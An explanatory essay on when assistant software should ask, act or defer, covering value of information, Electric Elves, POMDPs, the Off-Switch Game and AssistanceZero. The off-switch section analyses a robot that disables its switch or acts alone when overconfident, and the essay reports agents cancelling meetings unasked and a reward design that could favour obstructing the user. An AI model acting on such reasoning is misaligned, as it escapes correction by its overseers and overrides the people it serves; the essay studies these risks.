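Suppose a user tells a program to book a flight to Portland. Both Portland, Oregon, and Portland, Maine, have airports. Based on the user's earlier trips, the program estimates a probability of 0.7 that the user means Oregon and 0.3 that the user means Maine. A booking to the right airport is worth 10 to the user, and a booking to the wrong one is worth 0.

If the program books now, it should choose Oregon, which has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. If it asks first and the user answers clearly, it will book the right airport, which has a utility of 10. The answer is therefore worth 10 − 7 = 3, and the program should ask if the question would lower the user's utility by less than that. If the fare is about to expire while the user is giving a talk, and interrupting them would lower their utility by 4, the program should book Oregon and accept a 30% chance of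 being wrong.

More generally, let b be the program's belief, meaning the probability b(θ) that it gives to each possible goal θ. Let U(θ, a) be the utility of action a when the goal is θ. The value of acting now is the expected utility of the best action:

V(b) = maxₐ Σ b(θ) × U(θ, a).

After an answer y, the program has a new belief, b|y, and can choose the best action for that. Averaging over the possible answers to a question q gives

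VoI(q) = Σ p(y) × V(b|y) − V(b).

The program should ask a question q if VoI(q) is greater than the cost of asking it, c. If several questions pass this test, it should ask the one with the largest difference between VoI(q) and c.

The formula also covers questions whose answers leave some uncertainty. Suppose that out of 100 requests like this one, 70 are for Oregon and 30 for Maine, and the program asks whether the trip is for work. If 56 of the Oregon users and 12 of the Maine users would say yes, the program should book Oregon after a yes (56 Oregon users to 12 Maine) and Maine after a no (18 Maine users to 14 Oregon). It would be right 74 times instead of 70, so the question is worth 0.4.

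Now suppose 18 of the 30 Maine travelers would say yes. Of the users who say no, 14 want Oregon and 12 want Maine, so the program should book Oregon whatever the answer is. The question is worth nothing, even though a no lowers the probability of Oregon from 70% to 54%. A program that chose questions by how much they reduced its uncertainty could waste the user's time on this one.

### Why a fixed confidence threshold fails

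A simpler rule is to ask whenever the program's confidence in its best guess is below some fixed level, such as 90%. Suppose the program is 95% sure of Oregon and asking subtracts 1 from the value of the outcome. Booking now is worth 9.5 and the answer would add only 0.5, so the program should book without asking, which is also the result under the 90% rule.

Suppose instead that the trip is for the user's own wedding, and the stakes are ten times higher. The right booking is worth 100, booking now is worth 95, and the user's answer is worth 5. The program should ask, but its confidence is still 95%, so under the fixed threshold it books without asking. When little is at stake, the same rule can make the program ask when it shouldn't. If the user only wants tomorrow's weather in Portland, and the right forecast is worth 1, the user's answer is worth 0.3 at 70% confidence. Under the fixed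 threshold the program still asks, even though the interruption does more than three times as much harm as the answer does good.

If there are two possible goals and the user's answer is always correct, the value of information is (1 − p) × S, where p is the program's confidence in the likelier goal and S is the difference in utility between a right and a wrong action. The program should ask when p is below 1 − c/S, where c is the utility lost by asking. If c is 1, this threshold is 90% for the ordinary trip and 99% for the wedding, and the program should never ask about the weather. LookOut's upper threshold follows the same logic, and the program could recalculate it from the user's utilities.

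Confidence also doesn't measure how good the second-best action is. A user flying to London might have a slight preference between Heathrow and Gatwick, with the preferred airport worth 10 and the other worth 9. Even if the program has no idea which one they prefer, a guess is worth 9.5 on average, so the user's answer adds only 0.5.

In two experiments in *Act or Clarify?* (2026), people tended to seek clarification in proportion to the risk of a substantial loss. The paper models the choice between acting and asking by expected regret, which is how much someone can expect to lose by acting now instead of with full information. For the first Portland booking, this is 0.3 × 10 = 3, the same as the value of a perfect answer.

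### From Howard to spoken dialogue

Raiffa and Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) used this kind of calculation to decide whether an experiment was worth running. Ronald Howard developed it in *Information Value Theory* (1966), using the example of a company that is bidding for a contract and knows neither its own costs nor its rivals' lowest bid. He calculated how much the company should pay to learn either one, and found that learning the rivals' bid was worth far more than learning its own costs. Learning both was worth slightly more than the sum of their separate values, so valuing pieces of information one at a time can undervalue a set of them.

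Horvitz and Tim Paek applied the idea to spoken dialogue, where a program may be unsure of the user's words as well as their goal. *Uncertainty, Utility, and Misunderstanding* (Paek and Horvitz, 1999) describes the Bayesian Receptionist, a prototype for handling requests that usually went to Microsoft's front desks. In one demonstration, after two false starts, a visitor asked how to get to building 25. The system inferred that the visitor most likely wanted a shuttle, with directions close behind, but neither goal was probable enough to act on.

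The system then calculated the value of information for each thing it could find out. The most useful was whether the visitor's request was about directions, because the answer would distinguish between the two leading goals. Using a second Bayesian network, the system inferred that the visitor was paying attention but that it had not heard their words clearly. It therefore apologized for possibly mishearing and asked whether they wanted directions. The researchers had typed the visitor's words into a text box, so the demonstration tested the reasoning but not the speech recognition.

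The Receptionist assigned different penalties to different questions. The penalty was fairly small for asking about a particular word, but it started high for asking about an abstract concept such as transportation, which could sound odd. It also rose rapidly with each further question about the same request. To measure such penalties, Paek and Horvitz asked 104 people to imagine a receptionist who had not understood them. The participants clearly preferred being asked to repeat themselves over being told that the receptionist needed more information.

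The researchers concluded from this work that a system might sometimes do better to pretend that it had misheard. This makes sense if the only drawback of a question is that it irritates the user. But a user who believes that the system misheard will probably repeat the same words more clearly, even though the system needs a different explanation. Paek and Horvitz (2000) themselves point out in *Conversation as Action Under Uncertainty* that users can help more when they know what kind of failure has occurred.

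That paper describes Quartet, the architecture behind later versions of the Receptionist and behind a program for controlling slide presentations by voice. An exact calculation of the value of information would have to consider every possible sequence of questions and answers. Quartet used a "greedy" approximation, which finds the best single thing to learn next and then repeats the calculation. Researchers studying medical diagnosis had found in 1968 that this approximation worked reasonably well.

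*Harnessing Models of Users' Goals to Mediate Clarification Dialog* (Horvitz and Paek, 2001) describes DeepListener, which interpreted spoken replies to LookOut's offers. Its utilities were assigned directly, as LookOut's were, and covered five actions in each of five situations. Its main advance was to combine evidence from several replies, much as Lumière had done with user actions. In one session, a user about four feet from a laptop's microphone, in a room with noisy fans, said "okay". DeepListener recognized this with low confidence and asked again. The user said "yes", which it also recognized with low confidence, but the two replies together were enough for it to go ahead.

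All three papers illustrate their systems with sample conversations, and none compares how well people did with and without the method. The best measurements come from a later study of a related choice, when to transfer a caller to an operator. In *Complementary computing*, Horvitz and Paek (2007) studied about 60,000 calls to Microsoft's automated telephone directory. The system connected only 45% of callers by itself, while 25% asked for an operator and 13% hung up. At each step, the proposed policy compared the expected time to finish with the automated system against the expected wait for an operator, and transferred the caller if the operator would be quicker.

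For callers who did not hang up, the models predicted how the call would end with 75% to 90% accuracy, depending on the step. This was 13 to 23 percentage points better than always predicting the most common outcome. When the researchers replayed recorded calls with waits of 20, 40 and 60 seconds for an operator, the policy shortened the average call. They assumed that operators always gave immediate, accurate help, and they could not test how callers would have reacted. Still, the study shows the benefit of defining loss in units that a designer can measure, in this case seconds.

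### Letting a language model do the estimating

Horvitz and Paek had to build a new model of users' goals for each application. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use a language model to supply the estimates instead. Their agent repeats these steps:

1. It prompts the language model for a probability for each possible goal.
2. It generates a few candidate questions with a limited set of answers, such as yes or no.
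3. For each question, the model predicts how a user with each goal would answer. Weighting these predictions by the current belief gives the probability of each answer.
4. The agent adds each imagined answer to the conversation and prompts the model to estimate the probabilities again. It then calculates how much the best action would be worth.
5. It averages these values and subtracts the value of acting now and the cost of the question. If the best question has a positive result, the agent asks it and starts again with the real answer. Otherwise it acts.

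Dong and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, two models from 2025, on four tasks.

| Task | What the agent had to work out | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing game | Which of 100 animals is the target | 1 if right |
| Diagnosis | Which of 15 conditions a patient has, starting from a real conversation with a doctor | 10 if right |
| Flights | Which of three flights a user would prefer, given five earlier choices | Depends on the user's preferences |
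| Online shopping | Which product a user wants, after the researchers removed details from the request | 0 to 1, as judged by another model |

The researchers compared the method with four simpler policies: acting at once, asking a fixed number of questions, telling the model to ask when necessary, and asking until the model's confidence passed a threshold. For the fixed-number and threshold policies, they tried several settings and used the best one in the comparison.

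Dong and colleagues report that their method matched or beat the best baseline in 18 of 20 conditions. The comparison is demanding because the baselines' settings were chosen with knowledge of the scores. However, the count seems to treat near misses as matches. With GPT-4.1 and a cost of 0.05 per question, for example, the method scored 0.52 on shopping, while acting at once scored 0.54.

The clearest test of the argument about stakes combines ten animal games and one diagnosis into a score with a maximum of 20. With GPT-4.1 and a cost of 0.05, the method scored 9.07, and the best confidence threshold, 90%, scored 7.84. Judging by their accuracy and question counts, nearly all of the difference came from the diagnosis, where the stakes were higher, as we would expect from the wedding example. On the animals, both earned about 1.7 points after costs. On the diagnosis, the method earned 7.4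 points and the threshold 6.2, because the method asked eight questions on average instead of six and a half, and was right 78% of the time instead of 65%.

In one transcript, the agent stopped after eight questions about an animal, when another question was no longer worth asking, and correctly guessed an alpaca at 55% confidence. The threshold policy would have continued to question 17 and made the same guess. In a diagnosis, the threshold policy stopped after nine questions with 90% confidence in the wrong condition. The agent asked four more and identified the correct condition.

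A designer who knew the stakes could have done nearly as well with much simpler rules, but the method's advantage is that it doesn't require anyone to find those rules first. Asking ten questions in every diagnosis earned 7.3 points and using a 70% threshold for the animals earned 1.7, for a total of 9.0.

### When the method asked too much

With Gemini 2.5 Flash, Dong and colleagues repeated the combined game at five different costs per question.

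| Cost per question | Best baseline | Its score | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90% threshold | 8.30 | **8.64** |
| 0.02 | 90% threshold | 6.88 | **7.72** |
| 0.05 | Five questions | 3.65 | **5.01** |
| 0.10 | 50% threshold | **2.28** | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | No questions | **0** | −0.96 |

The best baseline changed with the cost, which supports the case against a fixed threshold. The method led by 1.36 points at a cost of 0.05, though another table in the paper gives a lead of only 0.26 (4.05 to 3.79) for the same model, game and cost. The method lost at the two highest costs.

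The loss at 0.20 is more informative. An agent with correct probabilities asks only when it expects to gain more than the penalty for asking, so on average it cannot do worse than by acting at once. This agent did almost a point worse. Unless that was bad luck, which is hard to judge because the scores have no error margins, the agent overestimated what it would gain from asking. Such an error is harder to see when the penalty is small, but here each wasted question lost 0.20. The loss at 0.10 also fits this explanation, although the winning threshold had the advantage of being picked afterwards.

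The same problem seems to occur at lower costs. In the table with the smaller lead, Gemini asked an average of 4.2 questions per animal game at a cost of 0.05 each, or 0.21 in total, and guessed right only 15% of the time. It therefore lost 0.06 points per game, while guessing at once would have earned 0.01. The method still came out ahead overall because it did so well on the diagnoses.

One likely cause is the fourth step, in which the model estimates the probabilities again after each imagined answer. Under the rules of probability, these new estimates, weighted by how likely each answer is, must average to the current estimate. The prompts don't enforce this. Suppose the model becomes more confident whenever it sees another answer, so that any reply to an irrelevant question raises the probability of Oregon from 70% to 80%. The new estimates then average 80% instead of 70%, and the calculation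 gives the question a value of 1 when its true value is 0.

Dong and colleagues checked calibration by comparing the probability of each model's top guess with how often that guess was right. The models were reasonably well calibrated on animals and less so on diagnoses. The value of a question depends on how much the answer will change the model's beliefs, and this check does not test whether a model can predict that change.

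### Looking one question ahead

Like Quartet, the method considers only the next question, which should make an agent ask too few. Suppose a correct guess scores 1 and each question subtracts 0.05. With 100 equally likely animals, an immediate guess is right 1% of the time. A perfect yes-or-no question cuts the list to 50 and raises the chance to 2%, a gain of only 0.01, so an agent that looks one question ahead should guess at once. Yet seven such questions are enough to identify any of the 100 animals, for a net score of at least 1 − 7 × 0.05 = 0.65, compared with an expected 0.01 for guessing immediately.

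GPT-4.1 still asked more than 11 questions per animal game at that cost, and it earned more than it would have by guessing at once. This is probably because two errors partly canceled out: the agent didn't look far enough ahead, but it overestimated the value of the next question and so kept asking. Near the start of the alpaca game, the agent valued a question at 0.26, when the model reported 5% confidence in its best guess. With three possible answers ("yes", "no" and "maybe"), one reply can at most triple the chance of a correct guess, in this case from 5% to 15%, a gain of 0.10.

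This makes the method harder to improve one part at a time. Better-calibrated estimates could make the agent give up too early on tasks that need a series of questions, unless it also learned to plan over many turns. This risk is smaller when the stakes are high. With 15 equally likely conditions and a reward of 10, a question that halves the list is worth about 0.67, far more than 0.05, so looking one step ahead is enough for the agent to ask the first question.

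### What each question costs

Dong and colleagues assign every question the same cost, which they describe as a first approximation. Rising costs like the Receptionist's can give a quite different result. If the first question costs 0.5 and the cost doubles with each question after that, the fourth costs 4. The Portland question, worth 3, is then worth asking first but not fourth.

Questions also differ in how much they burden the user. Choosing between two airports takes a second, while finding a passport number may require getting up to look for it. A question about a medical condition can intrude on the user's privacy even if they can answer it instantly, and Dong and colleagues warn that an agent trying to reduce its uncertainty may seek sensitive information. The burden also depends on timing, since a question right after the user has typed a request barely interrupts them. An agent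 that gives every question the same penalty will tend to ask too many burdensome questions and too few easy ones.

Dong and colleagues call their method parameter-free because it has no threshold to tune, but it still needs a penalty for asking a question and a value for a right action, in the same units. In the experiments, the researchers chose both numbers and used them to score the agent, so the numbers matched what users wanted by definition. A real booking program would have to estimate them. If it sets the penalty at 1 when it should be 2, it will ask about the ordinary Portland trip whenever it is between 80% and 90% sure, and each time the user would have preferred that it just book the flight.

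## Planning help over many steps

LookOut treated each email as a separate problem, and the question-asking agent of Dong and colleagues looked only one question ahead. Choosing the best next step can fail when that step changes the value of later ones.

Suppose a program can suggest a folder when someone saves a file. A right suggestion gains the user 1, and a wrong one loses 1 by distracting them, so by the one-step rule the program should suggest a folder whenever it is more than 50% sure. Now suppose that each wrong suggestion also brings a one-in-five chance that the user turns suggestions off for good, and that future suggestions would have been worth 10. A wrong suggestion then loses another 0.2 × 10 = 2 on average, for a total of 3, and the threshold rises to 3 / (3 + 1), or 75%. A suggestion with a 60% chance of being right gains 0.2 on average under the one-step rule, but loses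 0.6 when future suggestions are counted.

Help also changes what the user does next, and so what the software can learn. If the software waits until the user has opened one folder, it may be nearly certain where they are going. If it makes a suggestion at once, the user may follow it just to have a look, as people did with bad advice in the Lumière study, and the software will learn less from their next click. But it can also learn from a rejected suggestion, because the user has ruled something out.

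### A model with a hidden part

Researchers usually describe such problems as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. This is a model of someone making a series of decisions without seeing everything that matters. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and the action, and not on how that state came about. For the folder program, the parts are:

- the state, which includes the open folder (visible to the program) and the user's goal (hidden from it);
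- the program's actions, such as suggesting a folder, asking a question or doing nothing;
- the probability of each new state after each action;
- the observations, which are mostly the user's clicks;
- the rewards, such as −1 for every click the user has to make.

Since the goal is hidden, the program works from its belief b about the goal, which it updates after every click, much as Lumière did. The value of an action a is

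Q(b, a) = r(b, a) + Σ p(o | b, a) × V(b′).

Here r(b, a) is the expected immediate reward, o is a possible next observation, b′ is the belief after it, and V(b′) is the value of acting as well as possible from then on. A one-step rule uses only r(b, a). Asking a question has a negative immediate reward because it bothers the user, but it can be the best action if the answer improves enough later decisions.

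The hidden part can also be the user's attitude. *When To Seek Help* (2024) models a robot whose supervisor has either high or low trust in it. The robot can't observe trust directly, so it infers it from the supervisor's behavior and considers how asking for help will affect trust when planning when to ask.

The sum makes these problems hard, because V(b′) depends on the action after next, and so on. With five possible actions and five possible observations at each step, ten steps can unfold in about 95 trillion ways, so every practical system leaves something out.

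### Electric Elves

In 2000 a research group at the University of Southern California began using software agents to handle some of its office tasks. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe's *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* describes the system, Electric Elves, which had ten regular users. Each had an agent called Friday that could reschedule meetings, volunteer its user to give a talk, and order lunch. Users were generally better than Friday at predicting whether they would get to a meeting on time. But asking them was disruptive, and if they didn't answer, their colleagues had to wait.

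The first version learned rules from examples. When a decision came up, Friday recorded about a dozen facts about the situation, asked what the user wanted, and asked whether it should make such decisions by itself in future. It then learned one set of rules for what to do and another for when to ask. When the rules told it to ask, it waited indefinitely for an answer. The researchers added a limit of five minutes, after which Friday acted alone, and this led to some dramatic failures:

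- Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director.
- Pynadath's Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out.
- One Friday postponed the same meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation that he didn't want to give.

Choosing one step at a time can produce a poor series of actions, as it did with the 50 postponements. Each delay was a small nuisance and may have been reasonable by itself, but one long delay would have been far better. The time limit caused a different problem by giving the decision back to Friday even when Friday was likely to make a serious mistake.

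Scerri and colleagues replaced the rules with plans for passing control between the user and Friday. For example, Friday might ask the user, postpone the meeting to gain time, ask again, and finally decide alone. The value of a plan depends on how good the user's and Friday's decisions would be, how soon the user is likely to answer, how much waiting harms the other attendees, and how much a postponement inconveniences them.

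In an invented example, the user's decision is worth 10 and Friday's own guess is worth 4. The user takes five minutes to answer on average, which gives a 63% chance of an answer within five minutes if they are equally likely to answer at any moment. Colleagues are already in the room, and their waiting lowers the value by 1 on average if the user answers in time and by 3 if not. Asking, waiting up to five minutes and then deciding alone if there is no answer is worth 0.63 × (10 − 1) + 0.37 × (4 − 3) = 6.04, which is better than deciding at once. If Friday first postpones the meeting by 15 minutes, which lowers the value by 1, nobody has to wait in the room and the chance of an answer rises to 95%. That plan is worth 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 4 − 1 = 8.7. But if the user has only a 10% chance of answering in those 15 minutes, the plan is worth 3.6, less than the 4 from deciding at once, so Friday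 should decide at once.

Friday planned with a Markov decision process that had 2,800 states for each meeting. The model had no hidden states because it used the user's location as a visible sign of whether they would arrive on time. The rewards ruled out a fourth postponement of any meeting. Users could also set absolute rules, such as never moving a meeting to lunchtime, and Friday looked for the best plan that obeyed them.

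Over seven months, the agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. Most users had about half of their meetings delayed, and Friday usually made at least half of those delays without being told to. The agents also chose the speaker for five of seven research presentations. None of the four failures happened again, and most of the remaining mistakes were about as minor as asking the user a few minutes too early.

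This is better evidence than Horvitz offered for LookOut, because the agents made real decisions for months. But the users belonged to the group that built the system, and the researchers compared the new version with the old one only by checking whether the old one's worst mistakes came back. They did not measure how much time users saved. Users also felt they had less privacy with their location posted on a web page, and some started arriving a minute or two early so that Friday wouldn't decide they were late and delay the meeting.

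Planning was not always necessary. The circumstances for choosing a speaker hardly changed from week to week, and three lines of code that asked the team leader and then decided alone gave nearly the same results as the planner. But in 70% of randomly generated problems, the best plan transferred control more than once.

### Users who tolerate different amounts of help

Hui and Boutilier (2006), in *Who's Asking For Help?*, studied a text editor that suggested word completions. The program estimated which of 36 types the user belonged to. Each type combined four lasting traits: how easily the user got frustrated, how much help they needed, how easily they got distracted, and how much they preferred to work alone. The program also tracked the user's frustration and need for help from moment to moment. For example, fast, repeated mouse clicks suggested frustration, and erasing many characters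 suggested a need for help.

The program made a suggestion when the expected reward was positive, given its beliefs about the user and the quality of the suggested words. In simulations, it identified the right type in all 36 cases, after 20 to 150 words of typing. This table gives the average reward per step for three of the types.

| Simulated user | Always suggest | Adapt to the user | Suggest if quality is high | Never suggest |
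|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs help and welcomes it | 1.64 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0 |
| Very easily distracted, fairly independent | −0.64 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0 |
| Very independent, easily frustrated | −10.89 | −1.89 | −2.93 | 0 |

Adapting did much less harm to independent users than constant suggestions did, and it still gave the others some help. It did better than the rule based on quality alone for 17 user types, about as well for 12, and slightly worse for 7. But independent users would have been better off with no suggestions, presumably because the program had to annoy them before it learned to stop. The simulated users also followed the program's user model exactly, which real people don't.

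Hui and Boutilier then recorded 45 people typing on an unfamiliar keyboard layout, used the data to improve the model, and tested it on four others. Three of the four preferred constant suggestions, although people typed fastest with no suggestions. The fourth disliked both versions that made suggestions selectively because he couldn't predict when they would appear, the same objection Shneiderman had raised. Four people are too few to support firm conclusions, and technical delays slowed the adaptive version.

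The pilot revealed a problem with the utilities. The program inferred that all four people needed help and were happy to take it, but it withheld suggestions because the researchers had fixed its rewards in advance. It also planned only one step ahead, so it would never make a suggestion just to find out whether someone liked getting suggestions. The researchers planned to use a POMDP to add such exploration.

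### Helping someone whose goal is hidden

In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) proposed a general model in which only the user's goal is hidden from the assistant. To infer the goal, the assistant needs a model of how a user with each goal would behave. It initially assumes that people usually choose good actions for their goal, then adjusts to the individual.

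Fern and Tadepalli's *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* shows that finding the best plan is still PSPACE-complete, and so at least as hard as any NP-complete problem, even when every action has a predictable effect. But the proof relies on users whose actions reveal almost nothing about their goal until it is too late to help, and most people reveal their goals much sooner.

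Fern and colleagues therefore used a shortcut. For each goal g, the assistant works out Q_g(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s if it knew that g was the goal. It then averages over the goals:

H(s, a) = Σ p(g) × Q_g(s, a).

This shortcut plans many steps ahead for each goal, but it assumes that the assistant will know the true goal after one step, so the assistant assigns no value to asking about it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) extends the shortcut to cases where the person and the robot both plan, and shows that it is exact if each can independently work out the same unambiguous match between goals and actions. The person's first action then reveals the goal.

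Averaging also helps keep less likely goals reachable. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes a case where the quickest plan for the most likely goal would make another goal unreachable. An assistant that averaged kept both goals reachable. It was safer than an assistant that picked a goal at random, weighted by probability, and followed the best plan for that goal. But in a problem where the assistant had inferred the wrong goal, averaging failed and picking at random sometimes helped.

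Fern and colleagues tested their assistant with 12 graduate students in two computer games. In one, players crossed a grid of rooms to fetch something, and the assistant tried to open the right door before each move. In the other, players cooked one of eight dishes, and the assistant could fetch, mix and heat ingredients. It could not pour them, because pouring is irreversible.

With the better version of the assistant in each game, players needed 339 actions instead of 750 in the door game, and 1,175 instead of 3,188 in the kitchen. The average savings were 55% and 64%. The figures without help assume a perfect player, so these savings probably understate the benefit to real players. An assistant that opened doors at random would have saved about 25%, and one that knew the goal from the start would have saved 78%.

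Looking further ahead added little. In simulations of the door game, searching three steps ahead raised the saving from 54% to 62%, but choosing each action took 2.6 seconds instead of 0.03. In the kitchen, the saving rose by about one percentage point at most. The simulated users followed the same model that the search used, so the benefit with real people could be smaller.

A mathematical result helps explain why simple methods did so well. If the assistant always suggests the step that suits the largest share of the remaining goals, weighted by probability, each mistake rules out at least half of them. When the suggested step suits at least half of the goals, the user's rejection rules those out. When it suits less than half, the step the user takes instead can't suit a larger share, so less than half are left. With 64 equally likely goals, the assistant can therefore make at most six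 mistakes.

This guarantee depends on users accepting every useful suggestion and losing nothing from a useless one. Those assumptions roughly hold when software opens the wrong door in a game, but not when it makes suggestions to Hui and Boutilier's independent typists.

The third test simulated a user making 810 recorded requests to open or save a file. An existing program that recommended folders needed an average of 1.37 clicks per request, compared with 2.6 for the Windows default. The new assistant needed 1.23, because it revised its recommendations after every click and considered folders that the user had never opened. This improvement was modest, and most of the saving over Windows came from the simpler, existing program.

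### Letting an informed person decide

The users in Fern and colleagues' model act as if the assistant weren't there. In an assistance game, the person is a second player. Both players receive the same reward, which depends on a goal that only the person knows at the start. The person can therefore act partly to inform the assistant, for example by laying the first row of bricks to show where a wall should go. If researchers fix a rule for how the person behaves, the assistant's problem becomes a POMDP again.

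*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes a very small game of this kind. A robot is considering an action worth U to a person. The person knows U, but the robot has only a probability for each possible value. The robot can act at once, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or propose the action and let the person allow it or switch the robot off.

A person who decides correctly allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so the result is worth max(U, 0). For any value of U, this is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. The same must be true of the averages, so E[max(U, 0)] is at least E[U] and at least 0. Therefore

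E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

The left side is the expected value of letting the person decide. The right side is the most the robot can expect if it decides alone, because it has to make one choice for all possible values of U.

Suppose the robot thinks there is an 80% chance that the action does 10 units of good and a 20% chance that it does 20 units of harm. Acting is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, and switching itself off is worth 0. Letting the person decide is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. The difference of 4 between letting the person decide and acting is the value of information, as it was for the flight to Portland. It is zero only if the robot is sure that the action won't do harm or that it won't do good.

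Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mainly asked whether a robot would let people switch it off. In their game, a robot that tries to serve a person but is unsure what they want has a reason to keep its off switch working, because the person would press the switch only to prevent harm.

### When the robot should decide alone

The inequality always holds, but letting the person decide is worth E[max(U, 0)] only if the person makes no mistakes and loses nothing by being asked. The game leaves out any loss from being asked. If being asked would lower the person's utility by more than 4, the robot in the example should act without asking.

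Human error can have the same effect. Suppose the person makes the wrong choice with probability ε, whether the action is good or bad. Asking is then worth 8 × (1 − ε) − 4 × ε = 8 − 12ε, which is less than 4 if ε is above one third. Most people should do better than that. But if the robot is 98% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9.4 and asking is worth 9.8 − 10.2ε, so an error rate of 4% makes acting alone the better choice.

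This is dangerous if the robot is overconfident. Suppose it believes the action has a 98% chance of being good when the true figure is 80%, and the person makes mistakes 5% of the time. The robot will act alone, which has an expected value of 4, when asking would have been worth 7.4. The argument for deferring to people is therefore weakest when the robot is confidently wrong, which is when people most need to be able to stop it.

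Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognized both problems. They point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. They also conclude that a robot will be hard to correct if it is overconfident and of little use if it is underconfident. Their model assumes that people are less likely to make mistakes when more is at stake, which is more forgiving than assuming a constant error rate. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any robot beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

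The game also makes the person the robot's only source of information. A robot that could learn about U another way might do better to disable the switch, investigate, and then decide for itself.

### AssistanceZero

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only in tiny worlds with about ten possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) used a version of the building game Minecraft with more than 10^400 possible goals. The person sees a plan of a house and builds it from blocks. The assistant sees the blocks and the person's actions, but not the plan. Both gain 1 point for each correct change and lose 1 for each wrong one.

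A standard reinforcement learning method, which improves behavior by trial and error, failed at this. Early in training, most of the assistant's changes were wrong and lost points, so it learned to do almost nothing. The researchers then rewarded it only for its own changes and added a training signal for placing the right blocks, but it still built only 7% of the house. They warn that rewarding only the assistant's own changes could be dangerous, because an assistant could gain by stopping the person from building.

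AssistanceZero separates working out the person's goal from choosing what to do. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. During training, the assistant uses these predictions to simulate many possible sequences of actions and learns from the ones that turn out best. Once trained, it did just as well without the simulations, so people didn't have to wait for them to run.

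The assistant also needed a realistic simulated person to practice with. Simulated builders that were trained only to score points finished at least 96% of a house in five minutes, while real people finished 42%. Assistants trained with these builders did worst when paired with other simulated people. Simulated builders that combined imitation of five real players with some planning gave better results. This finding matters for any method that, like Fern and colleagues', starts by assuming people are nearly rational. That assumption may be harmless when the task is finding a folder but misleading when the task is building a house.

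With this more realistic builder, AssistanceZero built 26% of the house and reduced the builder's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper, much as companies train chatbots on examples of good answers, built 3% and reduced the builder's actions only to 241.

Laidlaw and colleagues also tested the assistants with 16 people. After a practice round, each person built the same house alone, with each of the two assistants, and with an expert human helper, in random order. On average, they rated the imitating assistant's helpfulness 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero's 3.1 and the human's 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how it learned from corrections. When someone removed one or two wrong blocks, it often removed the rest.

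This is good evidence that the approach can work with far more goals than Fern and colleagues' methods could list one by one. Minecraft is still an easy setting for an assistant, because the goal is exact and never changes, and anyone can remove a wrong block. The reward also counts only blocks, so the assistant has no direct reason to avoid annoying the person.

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in the same way. One model would play a user with a hidden task, the assistant would talk with it over many turns, and another model would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. Rewarding the assistant for the final result would give it a reason to ask clarifying questions. They did not test this. A simulated user may answer a tenth question as patiently as the first, so the assistant could learn to ask far more questions than real people would tolerate.

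## What user studies found about unrequested help

Testing whether unrequested help from software benefits people requires real users rather than simulated ones. Experiments have measured how fast people work, how much they get right, whether they accept the help and how much they feel in control. These results don't always agree. People have often got more done with help that was accurate and easy to ignore, but they have also found it disruptive. Most of the experiments lasted two hours or less.

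### Menus and toolbars that change by themselves

Researchers first studied unrequested help with adaptive menus and toolbars, which change their contents or layout according to what the user seems likely to need next. *Exploring the Design Space for Adaptive Graphical User Interfaces* (Gajos, Czerwinski and colleagues, 2006) reviews the early experiments, including two by Shneiderman and colleagues. In 1989 he and Mitchell tested a menu that reordered itself to put the most used items first. People were slower with it, felt disoriented and strongly preferred a fixed alphabetical list. In 1994 he and Sears tested a menu that moved only a few popular items to the top, and people were faster and more satisfied with it.

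One likely reason is that the menus changed at different rates, and people can't learn a layout that keeps changing. The 1994 menu changed once per user in one study and once per session in another. In 2004 Findlater and McGrenere tested the same design with a menu that could change after every selection, and it did worse than an ordinary menu.

Gajos and colleagues compared three ways of adapting the toolbars in Microsoft Word. The first copied the buttons a person was likely to need onto an extra toolbar and left everything else in place. The second moved buttons out of their menus onto the main toolbar, which pushed other buttons aside. The third highlighted likely buttons in magenta. After doing realistic tasks, such as completing a flowchart, 26 volunteers rated the copying version significantly higher than unadapted Word, but they did not rate the moving version significantly higher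 than unadapted Word. Differences in speed were mostly too small to detect.

A second experiment required much less thinking. Eight researchers clicked whichever button the screen showed them, and they were significantly faster with copied buttons than with no adaptation. Moving buttons also seemed faster than no adaptation, but the evidence was weaker. In theory, moving should have saved more clicks than copying, because it promoted only buttons that were hard to reach. But copying does less harm when the software guesses wrong, because every button stays in its usual place.

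### A test of Shneiderman's objection

Shneiderman had argued that software acting on its own inferences becomes unpredictable and takes control away from users. Gajos, Everitt and colleagues (2008), in *Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces*, tested this by varying predictability and accuracy separately. They asked 23 volunteers to find and click 60 buttons in each of four rounds. An extra toolbar showed eight buttons, which included the right one either 50% or 70% of the time. In the predictable rounds, the toolbar held the eight buttons the person had used most recently, a rule that most participants worked out. In the other rounds, its contents changed at random within the chosen level of accuracy.

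| Toolbar | Seconds per round | Used when it had the right button | Felt in control (1 to 7) | Frustrating (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 50% accurate | 196 | 69% | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Random, 70% accurate | 176 | 89% | 4.3 | 2.6 |
| Predictable, 50% accurate | 199 | 73% | 4.4 | 3.5 |
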